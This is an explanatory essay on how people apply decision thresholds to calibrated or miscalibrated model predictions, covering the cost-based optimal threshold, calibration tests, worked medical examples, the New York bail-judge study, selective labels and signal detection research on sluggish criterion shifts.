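# When people misapply decision thresholds to model predictions, and what that means for system design

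## Predictions, error costs and the best threshold

A predictive model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a patient having pneumonia or a borrower defaulting. Doctors use such estimates to decide whether to treat, banks to decide whether to lend, and judges to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Each decision requires a threshold, a probability above which to act. Decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends only on the costs of the two possible mistakes. In practice, people often use a different threshold, misread the probability, or combine it badly with what they already know. A system designed on the assumption that they do none of these things may serve them poorly.

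### From data to a decision

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can be used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Engineers first train the model on past images, so that it returns a probability of pneumonia for each new one. They may then rescale that probability, sort it into a few categories, or compare it with a threshold and pass on only the verdict. The result is either the decision itself or advice to a doctor, who then decides. At some point, someone has to account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Engineers can do this during training, by penalising the worse mistake more heavily (weighted training), or afterwards, by adjusting the model's output, or they can leave it to the doctor.

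The number a model gives a case is its score, which should be a probability. Scores are calibrated if about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score, so calibration can only be judged over many cases. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues trace the idea to weather forecasting in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (2021), where they reproduce a table from 1920 that includes 15 forecasts putting the chance of rain at 40 to 49%. It rained after 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Some machine-learning models are overconfident, with scores too close to 0 or 1, and others are underconfident, with scores too close to the middle. Engineers can correct either problem after training by using held-out data to fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies.

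A model can be calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. If 14% of a hospital's patients have a disease, a model that scores every patient at 14% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients have it.

### Deriving the threshold

A false positive is acting when the outcome is absent, and a false negative is failing to act when it is present. Write c_FP and c_FN for what they cost, in any unit that suits: money, lost health, wasted time. Now take a case in which the outcome has probability p. Acting is a mistake only if the outcome is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Not acting is a mistake only if the outcome is present, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever

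(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

and solving for p gives p > t*, where

t* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This optimal threshold, t*, depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If they are equal, t* is 50%. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, t* is 80%. Autor and colleagues use an example in which missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as diagnosing one that isn't there, so t* falls to 1/100, or 1%. A doctor who follows the formula will treat many people who almost certainly do not have pneumonia, because missing a real case is so much worse.

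According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula for medicine in 1975, apparently before anyone else. Their later article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of ordering a test, which replaces the single threshold with two. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. The standard reference in machine learning is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Medical writers tend to prefer the form 1/(1 + B/H), as in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). This form gives the same threshold, with B as the net benefit of treating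 someone who is ill and H as the net harm of treating someone who is not.

B and H show more clearly than the word "cost" that an error cost is always a difference between two outcomes, because correct decisions have consequences too. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites values of −100 for a missed colorectal cancer, −11 for a detected one, −1 for a needless procedure and 0 for a healthy person left alone. A false negative therefore costs 89 (the gap between −100 and −11) and a false positive costs 1, so the threshold is 1/90, about 1.1%.

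Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by annoying an honest customer. It earns 2% on a legitimate payment that it approves and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Under the formula, the bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A single threshold would be wrong for most payments. Dominitz and Manski observe that medicine nonetheless tends to use one threshold for everybody. One of their examples is an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. That threshold is optimal only if a missed case is about 59 times as bad as a needless prescription for every woman the guideline covers.

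The hard part of setting a threshold is deciding how bad each kind of error is. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on how to determine the treatment threshold, which depends on how sick the patient is and how much weight the clinician and the patient give to each risk.

The derivation also assumes that acting does not change whether the outcome occurs, which is false for preventive treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different threshold for such treatment, the harm it causes divided by the share of events it prevents. For example, a drug that prevents half of all recurrent blood clots, and causes an equally bad bleed in 1% of the people who take it, is worth taking when the risk of recurrence is above 2%. The researchers suspect that some of the gap between the classic formula and what doctors do comes from applying the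 formula to treatments that violate its assumption. An analyst who compares users' decisions with t* may likewise be using the wrong threshold.

The p in the formula is a probability, but the user has a score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, this makes no difference. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that treating such scores as the true probabilities is the best way to turn scores into actions, whatever the decision and the error costs, and that only calibrated scores have this property. The theorem covers only rules that use the score alone, so a user who knows something the model does not can still do better. Dominitz and Manski conclude that, if a model is correct, a researcher can report its probabilities without knowing anyone's error costs, and each decision-maker can choose a threshold afterwards without loss.

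Real scores are never perfectly calibrated. Rothblum and Yona consider a patient with a score of 4% when the treatment threshold is 5%, which means that a false negative is 19 times as bad as a false positive. If the scores are calibrated, the patient should not be treated. If the scores may be far from the true risk, treating seems wiser, because the true risk can be at most 4 percentage points below the score but much further above it. They therefore suggest lowering the threshold somewhat when false negatives are much worse than false positives and the scores may be inaccurate. Dominitz and Manski likewise find that with a flawed model it is sometimes better to choose the model and the threshold together.

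### A thousand patients

Suppose missing a case is 9 times as bad as treating a patient needlessly, so the best threshold, t*, is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A model with calibrated scores sorts 1,000 patients into three groups.

| Score | Patients | Of whom ill | Cost of treating them all | Cost of treating none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 588 | 108 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 540 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 630 |

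A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 10% treats the lower two rows of the table, for a total cost of 108 + 240 + 30 = 378. No rule that uses only these scores can do better. A doctor who treats only when illness is more likely than not, a threshold of 50%, treats just the 100 patients in the last row, and the total cost rises to 108 + 540 + 30 = 678. Treating all 1,000 patients costs 858, and treating no one costs 1,278.

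It is easy to use a threshold of 50% without deliberately choosing it. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms use it implicitly because they aim for accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. The software library scikit-learn also uses 50% by default, although its guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, warns that this is most likely not optimal. In the guide's example, which uses credit records, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. At that ratio, a lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds 1/6, or about 17%.

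Suppose the doctor with the 50% threshold learns how bad missed cases are and lowers the threshold to 25%. That is more than halfway to the best threshold, but the total cost is still 678 because no patient has a score between 25% and 50%. Gaps between scores can also make mistakes harmless. Any threshold from 2% to just under 20% gives a total cost of 378, so a doctor could misjudge the costs of errors quite badly without increasing the total cost.

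A wrong decision raises the expected cost by (c_FP + c_FN) × |p − t*|, so the increase grows with the distance between the patient's probability p and the threshold t*. For a patient at 20%, the increase is 10 × 0.10 = 1, and 300 such patients account for the whole gap between 378 and 678. The increase is 6 for a patient at 70% and would be only 0.1 for a hypothetical patient at 11%.

### How users fall short

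That last figure bears on what one can reasonably ask of people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), Herbert Simon modelled choice by organisms with limited computational ability. He later called the idea bounded rationality, meaning behaviour that is sensible given the information and computing power a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* separates three kinds of theory. A normative theory sets the standard, a descriptive theory covers what people do, and a prescriptive theory recommends what they should do given their limits. Here t* is part of the normative standard, experiments and field data describe what people do, and system design is prescriptive. A design that ignores those data will not suit the people who use it.

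Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, divide the user's part into steps. The user starts with a prior belief about how common the outcome is, reads the display, updates the belief, and picks an action. Each step can go wrong, and an error in any of the first three leaves the user with a wrong belief about the case. A doctor who thinks the model exaggerates, and takes a score of 20% to mean 8%, will leave the middle group untreated and incur error costs of 678 despite using the correct threshold of 10%. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a theoretical model of how a decision-maker learns from predictions, shows that even an accurate, calibrated prediction can make outcomes worse when combined with a mistaken prior.

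The last step fails when the belief is right but the threshold is wrong. The doctor who stopped at 25% had a sluggish threshold, which moved in the right direction but not far enough. Users can also be inconsistent, treating one patient and sending home another with the same score. If the doctor treats a random half of the middle group, the total is 528. Users also have limited attention. If the doctor never looks at the score for one patient in five and leaves those patients untreated, the total is 558, even with perfect decisions on all the others.

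Such losses can outweigh the benefit of having a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the effect of a model's help into two parts: the most that an ideal user could gain from the added information, minus a penalty for how the actual user handles it. Without scores, the best policy for the 1,000 patients is to treat them all, which gives a total loss of 858. Ideal use of the scores reduces the loss to 378, a gain of 480. The doctor with the 50% threshold misses 300 of that gain and gets the other 180. But a doctor who used to treat everyone and now requires a score of 75% treats nobody, and the loss rises to 1,278, which is 420 more than without the model.

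Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that calibration alone was not enough to bring non-experts' decisions into line with a model's predictions. Engineers could also build the error costs into training, adjust the scores afterwards, show a probability or only a category, or let the user decide only some of the cases. The best design depends on which mistake the user tends to make. Rescaling the scores so that 10% appears as 50% would help a doctor whose threshold is 50% but mislead one who already uses 10%. Engineers may not be able to identify the mistake from decisions alone, because the doctor who demands 50% and the one who reads 20% as 8% treat the same 100 patients.

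## How to tell whether users apply the right threshold

If a model's scores are wrong, even a user who applies the optimal threshold perfectly will make avoidable mistakes, so an analyst should check the model first. The analyst should then find out what the user believed about each case as well as what the user did. Even a complete record of beliefs and actions does not rule out that the user considers one kind of error worse than the analyst does.

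### Testing the scores

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, so the optimal threshold is 10%. If only 8% of the 300 patients scored at 20% are ill, a doctor who trusts the scores treats all 300 and gives 276 needless treatments. Leaving them untreated would miss 24 cases, which is only as bad as 216 needless treatments. If 40% of them are ill instead, the scores are further from the truth, but treating the whole group is still right, so the miscalibration does no harm.

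In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule that miscalibration causes a loss only where the score and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold. There, the earlier formula for the loss from a wrong decision applies, with the true frequency in place of p. For the 300 patients of whom 8% are ill, the loss is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 each, or 60 in all.

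A single figure for a model's overall calibration can mislead. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) give an extreme example in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. On half of all days the forecast chance of rain is 50.01%, and it never rains. On the other half the forecast is 49.99%, and it always rains. Changing every forecast to 50% would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, so measures based on the distance to the nearest calibrated forecast put the error at about 0.01%. But a person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every day.

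An older measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between each score and the frequency observed at that score. It is 50.01 percentage points here, so it detects the problem. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, measures how much miscalibration harms decisions. It compares the payoff someone gets by treating the scores as true probabilities with the payoff they would get from perfectly recalibrated scores, and takes the largest gap across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

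Calibration decision loss is at most proportional to expected calibration error, so a small calibration error guarantees a loss that is small relative to the stakes. If the stakes are large, the loss can still be large. For example, when missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the treatment threshold is 1%. A model that scores every patient at 0.5% when 2% are ill is off by only 1.5 percentage points, but a doctor who relies on it treats no one. Compared with treating everyone, this loses 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 1 per patient, which is as bad as a false alarm for every patient.

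No finite sample is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues explain in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025). A model may give almost every case its own score, and a single outcome is little evidence of the frequency at that score. Analysts can measure the loss if they consider only corrections that keep cases in the same order, as common recalibration methods do, but they will miss some of it. In the rain example, swapping the two forecasts would make the umbrella carrier right every day, while the best order-preserving correction merges the forecasts and leaves that person right half the time.

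An analyst studying one decision has an easier job, because only one threshold matters. If it is 10%, the analyst needs to check whether the outcome occurs more than 10% of the time in cases scored above 10%, and less than 10% of the time in cases scored below it.

Miscalibration can also make users appear to apply the wrong threshold when they are applying the right one. Suppose the right threshold is a true risk of 10%, but the scores are twice the true risk. A doctor who waits for a score of 20% is then treating at the right threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that moving the threshold in this way works as well as recalibrating the scores, provided that the outcome never becomes less frequent as scores rise.

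Often the user knows that the scores may be off, but not in which direction. For this case, Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the payoff lost relative to the threshold that would have been best in hindsight. Let α be the largest possible gap between a score and the true frequency. If t* lies between α and 1 − α, the threshold stays at t*. If t* is below α, the threshold drops to 2t* − α, or to zero once α reaches 2t*. The rule for t* above 1 − α is the mirror image. With a t* of 5%, the threshold stays at 5% if scores may be off by 4 percentage points. It falls to 4% if they may be off by 6 points, to 2% at 8 points, and to zero at 10 points, which means the doctor should treat everyone.

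Rothblum and Yona tried a variant of this rule, based on average calibration error, on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. A model that did not use information on whether patients had been short of oxygen was much less well calibrated for those who had. In that group, applying t* to the scores was sometimes worse than having no model, and the more cautious threshold effectively removed the harm. But when there was plenty of training data, assuming large errors lost much of the model's benefit. A user whose threshold is lower than t* may therefore be sensibly allowing for calibration error, but whether this does more good than harm depends on how well calibrated the scores are for that user's own patients.

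### Comparing beliefs with actions

Suppose the scores pass these checks, but a doctor still leaves the 20% group untreated. Asking the doctor to estimate the patients' risk helps locate the mistake. If the doctor says 5%, the decision follows from that belief, but the belief is wrong. If the doctor says 20%, the belief is right and the doctor's threshold is too high. A doctor who says 20% but treats a random half of the group is being inconsistent, because no fixed threshold would split patients with the same believed risk.

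One answer is rarely enough to identify a doctor's threshold. The doctor who says 5% and doesn't treat might have a threshold of 10%, or equally one of 50%. With a threshold of 50%, the doctor would still make the wrong decision after the 5% estimate was corrected. An analyst needs cases with many different stated probabilities to find the point at which the doctor starts to treat.

The stated probabilities also have to be honest. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying for them with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. A common one charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a penalty of

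p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 2(r − p), so the penalty is smallest when r = p. Paying only for good actions gives much less information, because every belief above the threshold leads to the same action. An analyst cannot then distinguish a belief of 11% from one of 90%.

Some researchers have asked participants for both a probability and a decision, including in an experiment with radiologists. Fogliato and colleagues showed participants the profiles of criminal defendants and asked for the probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the data and confirms that no fixed rule linked the probabilities to the yes-or-no answers. Participants also did better on the probabilities than on the yes-or-no predictions, which suggests that their performance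 suffered when they turned beliefs into decisions. However, the pooled answers would also look inconsistent if each participant had a steady threshold but the thresholds differed.

A doctor who seems to apply a threshold inconsistently may be using information the model lacks. For example, the 300 patients scored at 20% might consist of two groups of 150, one with a risk of 4% and the other with a risk of 36%, which the doctor can tell apart by examining them. The scores would still be calibrated, because 6 + 54 = 60 of the 300 would be ill. By treating only the 36% group, the doctor would reduce the total cost for all 1,000 patients to 288, compared with 378, the lowest possible using scores alone. The model's records would look the same for this doctor and one who treats patients at random, since each treats half of the 300. Their stated probabilities would differ, and so would the outcomes,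 with 36% of the informed doctor's treated patients ill, compared with 20% of the random doctor's.

### Measuring what each error costs

Guo and colleagues propose a way to break down the loss when people choose between their own judgment and a model's recommendation. They first define a baseline, the payoff from always following whichever of the two is better on average, and a benchmark, the payoff of an ideal user who picks the better one case by case. The gap between these payoffs is the most that combining human and model can add.

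They then compute the payoff of an ideal user who must follow the model as often as the participants did when they disagreed with it. The gap between the benchmark and this payoff is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The gap between this payoff and the participants' actual payoff is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases. Suppose the baseline is 70% correct answers, the benchmark 90%, the constrained ideal user 88% and the participants 75%. Participants gained 5 of the 20 available percentage points, with a reliance loss of 2 points and a discrimination loss of 13.

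Guo and colleagues used the split to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with a model's help. Explanations of the model's answers had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the model too much. People did rely on it too much, but this barely affected their performance. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. These users needed help spotting the model's mistakes, and urging them to trust it less would have achieved almost nothing.

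In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it. We can't learn much from an experiment like this about how well people combine their own judgment with a model's.

The method can fail to detect inconsistent use of a threshold. Suppose we apply it to the 1,000 patients, using the number of patients treated in place of the number of recommendations followed. The doctor who treats a random half of the 20% group treats 250 people in total, and no way of choosing 250 people by score costs less than 528. The calculation would therefore attribute the whole loss to treating too few patients and none of it to the doctor's inconsistency. Splitting the payoff can supplement asking users for their beliefs but can't replace it.

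### What participants have to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can show bias only if an ideal reasoner, given the same information as the participants, could have worked out the best decision. Participants need to know the possible actions and outcomes, how the researchers will score each combination, and either the probability of the outcome or enough information to calculate it. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI assistance. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants the necessary information in at least one version of the experiment.

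An imaginary study of flight bookings illustrates the problem. Participants see a model's prediction of whether a flight will be late, together with its "confidence", and lose 50 cents for each wrong choice. The researchers don't tell them how often flights are late, or exactly what the confidence figure is a probability of. When participants who also see explanations follow more of the wrong predictions, the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But participants have to guess both missing facts, and a rational person whose guesses differed from the researchers' assumptions would also appear biased.

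A fair test also compares each decision with the best choice given what the person knew. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that how a choice turns out depends partly on luck. For example, a doctor who treats everyone in the 20% group will treat four healthy people for every sick one. Those four treatments will look like errors in hindsight, even though they were correct decisions.

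### When the user weighs the errors differently

The most serious objection to any claim that someone uses the wrong threshold is that they may weigh the errors differently than the researcher assumes. In an experiment, researchers can set the error costs by paying for results. But doctors and judges at work have their own views about how bad each mistake is, and a recommendation may change those views, for example if a judge expects to be blamed for ignoring it.

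Any single threshold t can be justified, because rearranging the formula for t* shows that t is optimal for anyone who thinks a false negative is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false positive. The doctor who treats only above 50% acts like someone who considers the two errors equally bad, and a doctor who treats above 25% acts like someone who considers a missed case 3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An analyst may have good reasons to believe the right figure is 9, but the doctors' decisions are not evidence for it.

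Observing how a participant's threshold moves when the charges for errors change helps, but less than one might expect, because the same movement can have different explanations. Suppose an experimenter charges 1 for each kind of error and a participant uses a threshold of 50%. The experimenter then raises the charge for a false negative to 9, which lowers the optimal threshold to 10%, but the participant moves only to 25%. The participant may be adjusting too little, or may dislike being wrong as much as paying an extra 3 for each error. In the second case, the effective charges for false positives and false negatives are 4 and 4 at first, then 4 and 12, so the optimal thresholds are 50% and 25%. Raising the charge for a false negative to 33 can test this second explanation, which predicts a threshold of exactly 10%.

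If a doctor treats low-risk patients and turns away higher-risk ones, and errors are equally harmful for both groups, no single threshold can explain these decisions. The doctor could still reply that the model's risk estimates are incomplete and that the patients looked different in person. An analyst has to look at outcomes to test that explanation.

Rambachan (2022) turns this idea into a formal test in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. Consider a judge who detains defendants before trial if their risk of missing court is above some threshold. The analyst doesn't know the threshold, and the judge may have any amount of private information. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, everyone released has a risk at or below the threshold, so the share of released defendants who miss court can't exceed it in any group. Everyone detained has a risk at or above the threshold,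 so at least that share of detained defendants in every group would have missed court. Suppose that 30% of released defendants in one group miss court, while at most 20% of detained defendants in another group would have. The threshold would have to be at least 30% and at most 20%, which is impossible. The judge could have done better by detaining more people from the first group and fewer from the second, whatever the relative cost of the two errors.

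The argument needs two assumptions. The first limits which characteristics can affect how a judge weighs a mistaken detention against a mistaken release. A judge may reasonably be more reluctant to detain a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old, so the analyst can compare only defendants for whom the judge would weigh these mistakes the same way. If every recorded characteristic could change that weighing, each group might have its own threshold and no valid comparison would be possible. The second assumption concerns what detained defendants would have done if released.

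### Outcomes that nobody observes

The difficulty with detained defendants is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right when an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that an officer refused and the model would have approved.

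Judging thresholds only from cases with known outcomes can give badly biased results, because people did not choose those cases at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the decision-maker has information that the data lack. If judges detain the defendants who seem most hostile in court, released defendants will be safer than detained ones with identical files. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. For the other patients, the researchers use experts' guesses about what would have happened, which they acknowledge are imperfect.

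A randomised trial solves part of the problem. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing loan officers who get a model's advice with officers who don't. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of applicants who would repay. If one group has fewer repaid loans, it must have refused more applicants who would have repaid, though nobody can tell which ones. The trial therefore shows the difference in harm from errors between the two groups. It doesn't show exactly how the model would perform by itself. Suppose the two kinds of error are equally bad, and 10% of all applicants are people the officers refuse but the model would approve. The difference between the model's error rate and the officers' could then lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide.

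In place of a randomized trial, Rambachan uses the fact that New York City courts assign cases to judges more or less at random within a given courtroom and shift, and that some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of a certain group, and 10% of the whole group are released and miss court. A lenient judge releases 90% of similar defendants, and 18% of the whole group are released and miss court. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have missed court, the total can't exceed 18% + 10% = 28% of the group. The strict judge has the same mix of defendants, so the people he detained who would have missed court make up at most 28% − 10% = 18% of the group. He detained 40% of the group, so at most 18/40, or 45%, of those he detained would have missed court. Without the lenient judge for comparison, that upper limit would be 100%.

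### Bail judges in New York

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Each judge heard at least 5,000 cases, and together they heard 243,118. Rambachan and Ludwig used data on defendants released by other judges to train a model that predicts failure to appear, then sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. For each judge, they checked whether released defendants in any band missed court more often than detained defendants in another band could have if released.

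They repeated the test under four assumptions about which characteristics might legitimately change a judge's error costs.

| Characteristics that may affect costs | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because some of the 25 judges would fail the test by chance. After it, between 5 and 8 judges made decisions that no threshold could justify, assuming their beliefs were accurate and the way they weighed errors stayed within the assumed limits. The result holds even if judges care about more than court appearances. When Rambachan and Ludwig allowed judges to weigh missed appearances, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, at least 20% still failed. When they counted either a missed appearance or a new arrest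 as the outcome, at least 64% failed.

The largest violations all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and every judge passed when the test covered only the middle six bands. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges who failed were underreacting to risk, meaning their decisions implied beliefs that differed too little between the safest and the riskiest defendants. This suggests a belief error, which advice about where to set the threshold would not fix. But the inference isn't certain, because a judge with accurate beliefs who decided some cases haphazardly would also release too many risky defendants and detain too many safe ones.

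Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that a judge's decisions can fail their test either because the judge mispredicts or because the assumptions about costs are wrong, and that the test cannot separate the two. They give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which the data omit. If some circumstance made defendants more likely to miss court and also made detaining them seem worse, a judge could be right to release them despite the risk. Trying several assumptions about recorded characteristics makes the finding more credible, but an unrecorded characteristic could still explain it. The data also predate a 2019 reform that greatly changed when New York judges can set bail.

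Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgment. A judge who perfectly ranked defendants by their risk of missing court would pass whether they detained everyone above 2% or only those above 90%.

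## How far people move their thresholds

In laboratory experiments, when the penalties for errors or the probabilities change, people usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers can set the penalties, decide how common the outcome is and record what happens in every case. They can't do this with court records, which don't show whether a judge misjudges risk, weighs errors unusually or knows something missing from the data. Most of the experiments use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence that psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s.

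### Evidence and the criterion

The theory treats a person's impression of a case as a single number that varies at random. Suppose a doctor judges how much each chest X-ray looks like pneumonia. Ill patients' X-rays leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so some healthy patients' X-rays look worse than some ill patients' X-rays. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the doctor's sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"). The doctor calls an X-ray positive when the impression exceeds a cutoff called the criterion.

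Researchers calculate sensitivity from the hit rate (the share of ill patients the doctor calls ill) and the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy patients the doctor calls ill):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A doctor with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2, and so does a doctor with rates of 98% and 50%. They are equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones, and differ only in how much evidence they demand before diagnosing illness. But if half the patients are ill, the first doctor is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%.

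The criterion can also be written as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more common an impression of that strength is among ill patients than among healthy ones. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), give the standard formula for the best criterion. With π for the share of patients who are ill (the base rate), and the error costs c_FP and c_FN from earlier, it is

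β* = (1 − π)/π × c_FP/c_FN

This is the optimal threshold in another form. By Bayes' rule, once the doctor has seen an image with likelihood ratio L, the odds that the patient is ill are L × π/(1 − π). The probability of illness exceeds t* exactly when these odds exceed c_FP/c_FN, and dividing both sides by π/(1 − π) gives L > β*. In the earlier example, 142 of the 1,000 patients were ill and a missed case was 9 times as bad as a needless treatment. For a doctor with no model, β* is therefore (858/142) × (1/9), or about 0.67, so the doctor should treat even some patients whose X-rays look slightly more typical of healthy people than of ill ones.

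The two rules always agree, but β* depends on both the base rate and the costs, while t* depends only on the costs. If pneumonia becomes more common and a doctor's criterion barely moves, the doctor probably hasn't updated their belief about how common it is. If the costs change and the criterion barely moves, the doctor is applying the wrong threshold. Experimenters can tell these mistakes apart by changing the base rate and the costs separately.

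### Why people stop short

Botzer and colleagues describe "sluggish beta", people's tendency to move the criterion too little, as a robust finding in signal detection experiments. One explanation is that people gain little by moving the criterion further. Psychologists at the University of Texas tested this idea with eight paid observers, who saw a dot on a screen and decided which of two categories it came from. The observers first practised with equally common categories and equal payoffs until their criteria were almost ideal. In later sessions, either one category was three times as common as the other, or correct answers paid 3 cents for one category and 1 cent for the other. Each change raised the best criterion from 1 to 3. The table shows the observers' median criterion.

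| | Unequal base rates | Unequal payoffs | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task (d′ = 1) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Easier task (d′ = 2.16) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3 |

With equal base rates, a criterion of 3 means choosing the lower-paying category only when its probability is above 75%. The median observer in the hard task chose it when its probability was above about 59%. Observers varied a lot, and one moved the criterion the wrong way when the payoffs changed.

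The observers had little to gain by going further. In the hard task with unequal payoffs, someone who ignores the payoffs can expect to earn $1.66 over 120 trials. A criterion of 1.4 raises this to $1.78, and the best criterion raises it only to $1.87. In Busemeyer and Myung's hill-climbing model, people make small changes to a cutoff to find out what pays. A learner like this may well stop once further changes add little to earnings. The cutoff matters more in the easier task, where setting it half a standard deviation short of the best one costs about 6 cents per 120 trials, compared with about 3 cents in the hard task. The observers did come closer to the best criterion in the easier task, which fits this explanation, but that might also be simply because the categories were easier to tell apart.

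A preference for being right can explain why observers adjusted better to unequal base rates than to unequal payoffs. Flat payoffs cannot explain the difference, because expected earnings depend on the criterion in exactly the same way in both cases. When one category is more common, the criterion that earns the most also gives the most correct answers, but when one category pays more, maximising earnings means accepting more mistakes. In the hard task, the best-paying criterion then gives 61% correct answers, whereas a neutral one gives 69%. Someone who cares about both money and accuracy will choose a criterion between the two.

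The same laboratory later tested this explanation by changing the feedback. After each trial, some participants learned which category was correct, while others learned what an ideal decision-maker would have answered. As the researchers had predicted, seeing the ideal answer brought people closer to the best threshold when payoffs were unequal, but not when base rates were unequal. This supports the earlier suggestion that participants may move their thresholds too little because they dislike being wrong.

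People may also misjudge how common each outcome is, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they still adjust their criteria too little when researchers state the base rate on the screen. However, people can know the base rate without knowing what it implies. Botzer and colleagues found that participants adjusted to base rates much better when a computer worked out the implications for them.

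### Whether the criterion moves at all

A more radical objection, made by Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2001) in *Misrepresentations of signal detection theory*, is that when base rates change, people change how they take in the evidence instead of shifting a criterion. Balakrishnan's case rests partly on confidence ratings. If people demand stronger evidence before answering "yes" when signals are rare, some of their hesitant "no" answers should be about items that look more like signals than like noise. Balakrishnan found no sign of this, even when only 10% of the items were signals. The evidence began to favour a signal at the point where the answers switched from "no" to "yes", as if the criterion had stayed neutral.

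Weidemann and Mueller defend the usual interpretation, that people move their criterion, in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts* (2008). They argue that confidence ratings can hide a real shift if people choose them more erratically than they choose between "yes" and "no". Kornbrot reanalysed Balakrishnan's 1999 data in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* and found that participants controlled their bias by every measure except one.

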